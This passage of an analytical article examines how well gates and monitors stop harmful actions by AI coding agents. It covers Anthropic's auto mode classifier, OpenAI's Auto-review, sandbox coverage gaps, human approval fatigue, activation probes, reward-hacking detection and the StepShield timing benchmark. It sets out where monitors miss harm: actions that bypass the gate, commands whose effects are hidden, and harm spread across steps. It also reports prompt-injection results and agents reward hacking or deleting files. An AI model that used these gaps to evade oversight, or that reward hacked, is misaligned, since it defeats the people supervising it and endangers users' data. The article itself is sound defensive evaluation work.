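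Recall was 96.1% on the hard version of a test called MonitoringBench. This figure is hard to compare with the others because the reviewer succeeds if it would reject at least one action in a trajectory, so a trajectory with several harmful actions gives it several chances. The 90.3% figure also does not show that Auto-review is better than auto mode at catching overeager actions, because OpenAI's cases are synthetic while Anthropic's are real, and Anthropic's 52 cases are compatible with a sensitivity of up to 91%.

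### Harmful actions that never reach the gate

Recall describes only the cases the reviewer receives. To find the share of all harmful actions that a gate catches, we have to multiply:

overall sensitivity = share of harmful actions that reach the gate × recall on those actions

If half of the harmful overeager actions happen inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check them, its overall sensitivity to these actions is 0.5 × 90.3%, or about 45%. A perfect reviewer would raise this only to 50%. The hospital pharmacists had the same kind of limit because they checked only 31% of eligible patients.

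OpenAI does not report the share of harmful actions that leave the sandbox. It should be much higher than 7.2%, the share for all actions, because sending data out or changing files outside one folder requires permission. The sandbox also limits the damage from actions it confines to that folder, but the damage can still be serious. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, left Codex out of their comparison of gates partly because most of the harmful actions in their tests, such as deleting source code, would never reach its reviewer in the default sandbox.

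Auto mode has the same limitation with edits to project files. Of the 253 actions that changed something in the study by Ji and colleagues, only 160 reached the classifier. The classifier missed 70.3% of the harmful actions that reached it and 81.0% of all harmful actions, giving sensitivities of 29.7% and 19.0%. The ratio of 19.0 to 29.7 implies that about 64% of the harmful actions reached the classifier, so even a perfect classifier would have missed the other 36%. The gap was widest in clean-up tasks, where the agents often edited files directly because the command-line tool they expected was missing. It would probably be smaller on a machine that had the tool.

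Coverage may also explain a result that Anthropic published in August. It commissioned Trajectory Labs to run prompt injection attacks on both products. With full access and no gate, 19.03% of attacks on Codex succeeded, compared with 5.83% with Auto-review. This 69% reduction is far less than expected from a recall of 99.3%. Some attacks may have used actions that need no approval, or they may have been harder to recognise than OpenAI's synthetic cases. Each Claude model tested in auto mode faced 720 attempts, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode, so the test provides little evidence about how well its gate works. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon after the test.

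An operator can increase coverage by sending more kinds of action to the gate, at the cost of more false alarms and more delay.

### When the text of a command is not enough

A gate can also miss harm that isn't visible in the command. Wu and colleagues give the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and rebuilds a program. A separate file in the project determines what the command deletes. In one project, it removes only files that the computer can regenerate, while in another it removes the source code and its history. A classifier that reads only the command can't distinguish the two cases because the text is identical.

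Wu and colleagues therefore built Caper, a gate that tries out each command before judging it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's working environment, runs the command with the network switched off, and records which files changed and what the command tried to contact. A language model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason.

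The researchers tested this on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command. In Claude Code, harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks with the built-in gate and in 6.9% with Caper. Both gates used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as the judge, so the 62.7% figure does not measure auto mode with its normal classifier. On SABER, a broader set of 682 tasks, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

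The report of effects also reduced false alarms. In the researchers' own test program, the same model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins without the report and 1.0% with it. Hospital pharmacists benefited similarly from waiting for culture results, but they had to let treatment begin first, whereas Caper gets its report while it can still cancel the effects.

This works only for effects that stay inside the saved environment. If a command sends an email or changes a remote database, Caper can record the attempt but cannot let it through and then undo it. A program can also behave differently the next time it runs.

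Showing the agent the effects afterwards works less well. YoloFS, another system in the comparison, shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and lets it undo them. Harm remained in 35.3% of the dangerous tasks, because the agent often left the changes in place. Of the 36 runs where it never undid anything, 33 ended in harm.

### How errors add up over a long task

A false alarm rate of 0.4% looks negligible for one action, but an agent may take hundreds in a single task. If each harmless action has a chance f of triggering a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in n checked actions is:

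1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 0.4%, this gives the following results.

| Checked actions | Expected wrong blocks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 50 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 200 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 98% |

Used alone, the fast filter would wrongly block about 17 in 200 checked actions, which is the practical reason for accepting a second stage even though it raises the miss rate.

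Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If the classifier misclassifies a harmless command because of how a company's systems work, it may block that command repeatedly in one session and never in another. Wrong blocks would then occur in fewer sessions than the formula predicts, but each of those sessions would contain more of them. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, contain a denial, right or wrong. If every denial were wrong and the errors were independent, that would correspond to about 26 checked actions per session.

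Denials accumulate more slowly when fewer actions are checked. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer denied 7 of 10,000 actions, so a task with 200 actions of any kind would have about a 13% chance of at least one denial, if denials were independent. The drawback is that the reviewer never checks 93% of the actions.

Misses add up too. If an agent makes ten separate harmful attempts and the gate has an 83% chance of catching each one, there is an 84% chance that at least one gets through.

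### Why a denial comes with a reason

If every wrong block ended the task, more than half of the tasks with 200 checked actions would fail. Claude Code and Codex therefore let the agent continue after a denial. Both give the agent a reason and instruct it to find a safer way and not to work around the block. Anthropic says that a false alarm then usually leads to one extra attempt. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of its denials.

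An agent that knows why its command was blocked can change the part of its plan that caused the problem. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, the user asked the agent to deploy a program with a particular tool, which would also have overwritten the source code. Caper blocked the command and explained why. The agent then copied the files into place itself. This deployed the program and left the source code intact.

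The user can also overrule a denial. In Codex, the user can approve the exact action for one retry, but the reviewer examines it again and may still refuse. In Claude Code, an approval has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, a user who allows the agent to overwrite shared history must also name the branch, the line of work that it would overwrite.

Both products limit how often the agent can try again after a denial. Claude Code's auto mode pauses after 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session, and the user then has to approve actions by hand. Codex stops its current turn after 3 denials in a row or 10 within the last 50 reviews.

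Three denials in a row are strong evidence that something is wrong. If false alarms were independent, a harmless task with 200 checked actions would have only about a 1 in 80,000 chance of three in a row. Probably either the agent keeps attempting something it should not do, or the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. A person can usually tell which, and another automatic retry would not help in either case. With the same 83% sensitivity, stopping after three denials in a row also reduces the chance that one of a series of repeated harmful attempts gets through, from 84% to 43%.

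Some agents run with no person available to take over. In March, auto mode ended such a run when it reached the limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode still blocks the action but now lets the agent keep working. This saves the rest of a long task but allows the agent more attempts.

### Cost and delay

In August, Anthropic stopped charging individual and team subscribers for the text the classifier processes. It can still charge business customers who use its Enterprise plan or programming interface. Each check processes part of the session's history as well as the new action, so checks can become more expensive as a session grows. In some sessions, Anthropic now runs the check on its own servers as part of the agent's normal requests, which avoids a separate charge. If those servers return no verdict, Claude Code denies the action rather than running it unchecked,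 so a technical fault can cause a false alarm.

Anthropic describes the delay as one extra round trip to its servers per check. Wu and colleagues timed a comparable language model acting as a gate. The median check took 3.3 seconds, and 5% took longer than 11.4 seconds. At the median speed, 200 checks would add 11 minutes to a task. The model cost about 1.7 US cents per task. Auto mode's delay is probably shorter, because its filter gives a one-word answer and clears more than 90% of checked actions without further reasoning. Caper was no slower than the model alone. Its median was 3.2 seconds, and it cost 1.9 cents per task. Caper runs each command before checking it, which added about half a second when it approved the command and 1.5 seconds when it had to restore the saved copy.

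## The approval prompt: how well people work as a gate

The user knows the project and has the most to lose, so asking them to approve each command seems cautious. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that measured how often people in the user's position stop a dangerous command.

### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

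The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the testers' decline, but part of the decline may have occurred because testers who read every prompt slowly finished before reaching 50, which would leave mostly fast clickers in the late results.

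Anthropic also reports how the two sets of verdicts overlapped.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Suppose a command could run only if the tester and the classifier both approved it. This is parallel testing with the "either" rule. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone.

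The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16, and the gain would have been 1.5 points. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise as harmful, but the correlation between their errors is only about 0.09. The gain is small mainly because a check that catches 13.6% of harmful cases adds little to one that catches 89%.

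Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no stake in the code. A developer whose own database is at risk would probably read more carefully, but people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual. The experiment measured only misses, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the experiment did not test the classifier's main weakness, judging whether a vague request authorises an action.

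People did much better in a smaller experiment with different conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and payments. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action refused those seven 59.6% of the time. Thirty of them allowed one of the seven, a phone call to confirm a flight, which many may have welcomed. Without that call, the refusal rate would be 68%.

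Yan's experiment had only 18 prompts, and each described an action in plain language. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these differences mattered most, but a coding agent's user is in a situation much more like that of Anthropic's testers.

### What users do with real prompts

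Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic suggests that many are clicking by reflex. The approval rate alone can't establish this, because if 1 in 1,000 commands were harmful, a user who judged every command perfectly would still approve 99.9% of them. The testers refused clearly dangerous commands only four or five times as often as users refuse commands in general, which is better evidence of inattention.

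By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Many of these rejections may reflect a preference for another approach rather than a safety concern, but they show that users do object when they can easily judge what they are shown.

Many users bypass some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let everything run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often.

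Anthropic also compared harm in real work, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Actions that the user had not explicitly requested caused serious harm, such as the loss of rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

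This comparison has the advantage of measuring harm in real projects, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing safer work. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the pipeline flags. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions out of every 100,000 of each, auto mode would have more harmful sessions (72 versus 63) despite its lower percentage. Anthropic does not report how many sessions of each kind it flagged.

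### Why people approve so much

The prompt often leaves out information a person needs to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without a prompt. In 31, a prompt appeared but showed a command without its effect on the files. A few reports had both problems. Neither a user nor a classifier can tell what a script will do from the command `python3 setup.py` alone.

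Developers also seem to treat checking code and checking actions as separate jobs. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Reviewing the code would not reveal that the agent had deleted a folder or read a file of passwords. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices were more likely to approve actions without a close look, so awareness of the danger does not seem to be enough to make developers check.

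For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Participants examined requests more or less closely depending on time pressure, trust in the agent and the importance of the task. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. Yet a tired user can quickly switch off permission prompts or click "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 62% of Claude Code's users have done at least one of these.

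Scrutiny may also decline over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents proposed to open-source projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient. However, the agents received updates during the study that may have improved their code, so some of the extra approvals may have been deserved.

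### Drug alerts in hospitals

Medical researchers have studied a similar prompt for more than two decades. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software checks it against the patient's other drugs and allergies and shows an alert if it finds a conflict. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert, which makes the doctor the second of two tests in series.

Doctors override most alerts about drug interactions. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of these alerts and found an override rate of 79.8%. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

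Doctors can be right to override an alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of several kinds of drug alert. Expert reviewers judged anywhere from 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. Doctors often explained that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble.

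Estimating how much doctors miss requires separating appropriate overrides from mistaken ones. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covered 24,849 drug interaction alerts in primary care, after the clinics had screened out unimportant ones. Doctors accepted 40%. Reviewers examined 496 overrides and found 68% appropriate. If that sample were typical and every accepted alert had been correct, then for every 100 alerts, doctors accepted 40 and wrongly overrode 19. They would have acted on about two-thirds of the alerts that mattered, even though they overrode 60% of all alerts. The sample came from the doctors with the most overrides, so the true figure could be different.

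Clinicians seem less likely to accept alerts when they receive more of them and when the alerts repeat. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed records from 112 primary care clinicians, who received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Clinicians with more patients did not accept fewer reminders, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

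These are differences between clinicians, so they don't prove that cutting reminders would raise acceptance. They suggest that an agent's operator should first check how many prompts each task produces and how many repeat a question the user has already answered. Ancker and colleagues could not establish the same pattern for drug alerts, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them.

In *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*, Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2024) report a randomised trial with 9,887 patients. Nine Dutch intensive care units switched, in random order, to a system that showed alerts only for high-risk drug combinations. Patients then received 12% fewer of these combinations. Five units already had interaction alerts and four did not, so the result combines the effect of removing unimportant alerts with the effect of introducing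 important ones.

Another option is to make an alert harder to dismiss. In a trial that Penn Medicine describes, clinicians saw an alert when they ordered the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that interacts with it. In the group whose alert almost completely blocked the order, clinicians dropped the order after 57.2% of alerts, compared with 13.5% in the group with standard practice. The stronger alert led to about 85 more dropped orders. However, the University of Pennsylvania's ethics board stopped the trial after six months because four patients in the near-block group had received a drug they needed late, though none were harmed. Even a correct rule about a dangerous combination needs an exception for some patients.

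Changing what doctors prescribe may not be enough to improve patients' health. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, combined eight controlled studies with 43,413 patients. Alerts about drug interactions had a modest effect on prescribing. The studies did not show that the alerts reduced the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent, although the data do not rule out a sizeable benefit.

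### When a person adds value as the second test

The overlap in Anthropic's experiment makes it possible to compare ways of combining a person with a classifier. The table applies the experiment's rates to 100,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, with an assumed false alarm rate of 0.4%, taken from Anthropic's earlier test of auto mode.

| Arrangement | Prompts the person answers | Harmful actions stopped |
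|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 100,000 | 14 |
| Classifier alone | 0 | 89 |
| Both must approve every action | about 99,500 | 90 |
| Person can release what the classifier blocks | about 490 | 13 |

If the monitor and the person must both approve, the person answers about 99,500 prompts and stops, on average, about half an additional harmful action. Answering them would take about 220 hours at the pace of Yan's participants, who took about eight seconds per prompt.

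Letting the person release blocked actions takes far less time, but they may release many of the harmful ones. A person who approved as readily as the testers did would release 76 of the 89 harmful actions the classifier had blocked. Most people would probably be more careful, since nearly one in five of these prompts concerns a harmful action and they would know that a check had flagged every action they were shown. Even so, someone who refused 60% of the harmful actions, as Yan's participants did, would leave only 53 of the 89 blocked.

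How careful the person has to be depends on how much more damage a harmful action does than a needless block. If it does 99 times as much, the ratio used earlier for Monitor 2, then even if the person releases all 400 false alarms, having them review the alarms is worthwhile only if they also refuse more than 95% of the harmful actions.

Reducing the number of prompts alone may not achieve that. In another of Yan's groups, a model let eight harmless actions through and left ten for the participant to decide, including all seven that were out of bounds. These participants refused 53.9% of the out-of-bounds actions, no more than those who were asked about every action. The prompts did not include the model's reason for singling out an action. Participants in a third group wrote their own rules in advance, but they chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the out-of-bounds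 actions that came up.

A person can contribute more when the prompt is about something only they know. Most of the classifier's misses in Anthropic's earlier test concerned whether the user had authorised the action. The user can settle that question if the prompt presents it clearly. A user can judge "This will also delete three files that you did not create", but may not be able to judge a line of shell code. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts also make clear whether an action is reversible.

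For some actions, Anthropic does not let a quick approval override the classifier. Auto mode never approves sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This resembles the near-block on warfarin, except that users can still proceed when they have a legitimate reason.

Anthropic also advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose 1% of such changes are harmful and the classifier misses 11% of those. Suppose also that a reviewer spends five minutes on each change the classifier allows and notices half of the harmful ones. The reviewer would then stop about one harmful change for every 1,800 reviewed, which would take 150 hours. That is too much time to spend on routine edits, but it is worthwhile if a single bad change could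 destroy a company's live database.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the reviewer notices half of the harmful changes, and effort does not guarantee that. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent, ran tests and inspected its output. They still missed hidden defects because none of their checks could have revealed them, and they were about as confident on tasks where they missed more defects as on tasks where they missed fewer. A reviewer of a production change therefore needs a test that would give a different result if the change were harmful, such as a trial run on a copy of the database.

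## Probes and step-by-step monitors: checking while the model is working

Some in-progress checks follow a single answer as the model generates it and can cut it off mid-sentence. Others follow an agent through a task with many actions, perhaps for hours, and can stop it before it goes further. Developers have mostly used probes to monitor single answers and language models to monitor long tasks.

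### How a probe scores each token

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, at a series of stages called layers. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

A standard formula converts this score into a probability, with a score of 0 meaning 50%. Developers find the weights by training the probe on text already labelled harmful or harmless.

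Probes add little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

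A single token's score is unreliable, since a word like "attack" can raise it in a harmless question about network security, so the monitor has to pool the scores of many tokens. A plain average works badly on long texts. Suppose a prompt of 10,000 tokens contains a harmful passage of 50 tokens that score 5 each, while all the others score −1. The average is −0.97, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Taking the highest score would find the passage, but one odd token could then cause a false alarm.

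A moving average is a compromise between the two:

new average = α × latest score + (1 − α) × previous average

With α at 0.5 and a usual score of −1, one token that scores 5 raises the average only to 2, while five in a row raise it to 4.8. The monitor can update this average at every token while storing only one number.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compares ways of pooling on very long prompts, many close to a million tokens. Some of the prompts contained a request for help with a cyberattack.

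| Pooling | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest weighted average over 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The first two rows use the same kind of simple probe, so the difference between them comes from pooling. The probe in the last row also passes the activations through a small neural network and learns which tokens to weight most, which probably explains part of its advantage. None of these probes was trained on long prompts. Training on long prompts raised the cost 22-fold in the researchers' experiments.

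### Stopping an answer partway

Constitutional Classifiers++ is Anthropic's system for blocking answers that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A probe scores each token while Claude is writing. If the moving average exceeds a cut-off, a separate classifier examines the user's messages together with the answer so far. The system then combines the two results:

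final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the final score is too high, the system blocks the rest of the answer. It cannot take back text the user has already received, so an alarm near the end achieves little. Stopping an agent at any point before it finishes writing a command would keep the command from running.

Training a probe to judge unfinished text is hard because each label describes a whole conversation. Two conversations can begin with the same harmless question, and only one may turn harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate towards 50% throughout the shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the scores over 16 tokens and give the most weight to places where the average is highest. The probe can then treat the beginning as harmless without penalty, but it is penalized heavily for a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless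 conversation, because one alarm is enough to cut off an answer.

The researchers ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic for a month, from December 2025, without letting it block anything. The probe passed 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Even if every flag was wrong, the false alarm rate was only about 0.05%. Blocking everything the probe passed on would have stopped 110 times as much traffic as blocking only what the full system flagged.

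The next table compares the system with three earlier designs.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for the user's messages and the answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One larger classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Most of the last saving comes from replacing the small classifier with a probe. The small classifier uses about a third as much computing as the larger one and passes on about 10% of traffic. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit per exchange, the pair uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that. A probe that uses almost no computing and passes on 5.5% reduces the total to about 0.055, an eighth of what the pair uses. Because the probe uses so little computing per case cleared, the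 ordering rule for lung-clot tests also puts it first. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the extra computing is roughly 1% of what it takes to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the company's first system of this kind.

Miss rates are harder to establish. Cunningham and colleagues tested probes on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people had tried to get help with such weapons. With the cut-off set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the best probe missed harmful answers in about 1.4% of the exchanges. But the researchers counted an answer as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even at the last token, so the figure doesn't show how much harmful text the model had written before the flag.

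The probe and the classifier also made less correlated errors than two classifiers did, and worked better in combination. HIV laboratories benefit in the same way when their second test detects something different from the first.

### Passing on only the uncertain cases

Google's probes are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They use the activations that Gemini computes while processing the prompt, so they can act before Gemini writes an answer. Kramár and colleagues compared their chosen probe with a full language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a reviewer. They did not test whether a probe can flag an answer partway through.

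| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms, very long harmless prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Misses, short harmful prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses, very long harmful prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses, conversations that gradually turn harmful | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The probe uses less than one ten-thousandth as much compute as the model, and neither is better in every row. The probe does worst in the row where harm emerges over several turns, which is also the row most like an agent's task.

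Kramár and colleagues then combined the two using the "believe the extreme" rule from medical testing, so Gemini judged only the prompts with middling probe scores. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, a high probe score is never enough by itself to block an answer.

In one version, the probe passed 8% of prompts on to the model, and the combination had a lower error score than either the probe or the model alone. The score treats a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a miss, which suits a service with very few attackers. The researchers estimate that a combination that beats Flash costs about a fiftieth as much to run. The margins of error overlap widely, so the evidence that the combination matches Flash's accuracy at a small fraction of the cost is stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate.

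Probes are weaker when the operator can tolerate very few false alarms. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* tested how well probes find conversations that might lead to significant harm, with the false alarm rate set at 1%. The probes caught about 43% of these conversations, and a language model with 70 billion parameters caught about 55%. If 1 in 1,000 conversations were like this, only 4% of the probes' alarms would be correct. The study recommends using probes as initial filters. Adding 256 labelled examples from the setting where the probes would run made them better than the large model at ranking cases by risk. An operator would probably need to collect similar examples from their own agents.

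### Probes on agents

The error rates from Anthropic and Google concern people who ask a chatbot for dangerous help, where the harm is usually apparent from the conversation. An agent's harmful action may be an ordinary command that the user did not authorise, such as deleting the wrong folder. A probe trained to recognise talk of weapons would not detect that, so we cannot use a 0.05% false alarm rate in chat to predict how a probe would perform on a coding agent.

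Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, has built probes to detect reward hacking by agents. An agent reward hacks when it gets a good score on a task without doing what the task was meant to require, for example by copying a remembered solution. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three openly available models and three sets of agent tasks. To build the probes, the researchers compared average activations on simple code examples to find a pattern that accompanies reward hacking. The probes caught cases that language models missed when they read the agents' written reasoning. Goodfire suggests using the probes to pause runs in progress.

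An alarm is much more likely to be correct when the behaviour is this common. Only 1.8% of Monitor 1's alarms were correct in the earlier example, but 95% would be if half of all runs involved reward hacking. Probes that work well during training, where Goodfire mainly proposes to use them, could therefore produce mostly false alarms on agents that rarely misbehave.

A probe's usefulness also depends on the agent's environment. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* studied agents in simulated household and shopping tasks. Models trained on examples of reward hacking also did it in these tasks, especially where the environment offered a shortcut. The paper warns against relying on activations alone. A probe may detect an inclination to cheat when there is nothing to exploit, and stopping the agent would then prevent no harm. Operators can also use a probe's scores to choose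 which finished runs to review.

### Measuring whether an alarm comes in time

A monitor can detect nearly every harmful run of a long task but raise the alarm too late to stop the harm. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures when monitors raise their first alarm. The researchers used language models to write 9,429 coding-agent trajectories of 3 to 20 steps, based on 127 incident patterns such as stealing data, gaining extra permissions and destroying files. In each harmful trajectory, they marked the first step that departs from the authorised task in a way that causes or risks harm.

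The monitors saw one step at a time, before it ran, and only their first alarm counted. Felicia and colleagues used three measures of timing:

- The early intervention rate is the share of detected harmful trajectories in which the first alarm comes at the first harmful step or up to three steps later.
- The intervention gap is the average number of steps from the first harmful step to the alarm. It is negative if alarms tend to come before anything harmful has happened.
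- Tokens saved is the share of the harmful part of a trajectory that an alarm stops from running. It leaves out alarms that come too soon.

Suppose the harm starts at step 8. An alarm at step 10 is soon enough to count as early intervention, and one at step 15 is late. An alarm at step 3 counts as a detection under ordinary accuracy measures, but it does not count as early intervention, because the monitor reacted to harmless work and happened to be right about the trajectory.

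The main test used 108 harmful and 108 harmless trajectories based on new incident patterns. The last column is the share of harmful trajectories detected multiplied by the early intervention rate.

| Monitor | Harmful detected | Harmless flagged | Early intervention rate | Average gap | Harmful caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 23% | −5.0 steps | 20% |
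| 23 categories of policy rule | 24.1% | 25.0% | 8% | −5.3 steps | 2% |
| Language model (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 89% | −0.4 steps | 85% |
| Text patterns, then the model | 75.9% | 44.4% | 40% | −2.7 steps | 30% |

The text patterns detected 86% of the harmful trajectories, but their timing was no better than chance. A monitor that flagged every trajectory at a random step would have an early intervention rate of 24%. The patterns match code that also occurs in normal work, so they often raised an alarm several steps too soon. The language model usually raised an alarm at the first harmful step.

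Another model, o4-mini, flagged only 0.9% of the harmless trajectories. It detected 88% of the harmful ones, fewer than GPT-4.1-mini, but 97% of those detections were early, so it also caught about 85% in time. It cost 40 cents per 1,000 steps, compared with 30 cents for GPT-4.1-mini. It looks like the better choice for an operator who wants to stop agents automatically, although the 0.9% comes from a single false alarm in 108 harmless trajectories.

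The language model did much worse on a larger set of 1,278 trajectories, where it flagged 36.4% of the harmless ones and the text patterns flagged 18.6%. Felicia and colleagues trust the smaller set more because they had developed the text patterns on the same incident templates as the larger one. That explains why the patterns did better there, but the model's 36.4% also suggests that its 5.6% on the smaller set may not hold for other tasks.

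An alarm that counts as early can also come too late to prevent harm. If the first harmful step deletes a database and the alarm comes three steps later, the deletion and the next two steps have already run. For irreversible actions, only an alarm at the first harmful step is soon enough.

### A cheap cascade that stops too soon

The last row of the table is a cascade. The text patterns check each step first and settle 74.2% of them at no cost, and the language model judges the rest. This cuts the cost from 30 cents to about 8 cents per 1,000 steps. The saving hardly changes with the share of harmful trajectories, because most steps are harmless in any case.

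The cascade performs badly because the patterns can raise alarms that the model never reviews. The model alone flagged 5.6% of harmless trajectories, so nearly all of the cascade's 44.4% false alarm rate must come from these unreviewed alarms. The patterns also cleared harmful steps that the model would probably have caught. The "believe the extreme" rule doesn't work well when the first test's confident results are often wrong.

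The saving is tiny compared with the extra errors. If 1,000 trajectories matched StepShield's largest test set, they would average 12.7 steps each, and 81 of them would be harmful.

| | Model alone | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of monitoring | $3.81 | $0.98 |
| Harmless trajectories flagged | 51 | 408 |
| Harmful trajectories missed | 4 | 20 |

The operator saves less than three dollars but gets about 360 more false alarms and 16 more misses. Sending every pattern alarm to the model, as Anthropic's system does with its probe's alarms, would remove most of the false alarms, but it would cost more and would not catch the steps that the patterns miss.

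### Harm that no single action reveals

StepShield marks one step as the start of the harm, but some harm comes only from a combination of steps. Suppose an agent may spend up to $10,000 a day and makes four payments of $3,000. Each payment is within the limit, so a gate that checks one payment at a time would approve all four. The fourth brings the day's total to $12,000, which only a monitor with a record of the first three can detect.

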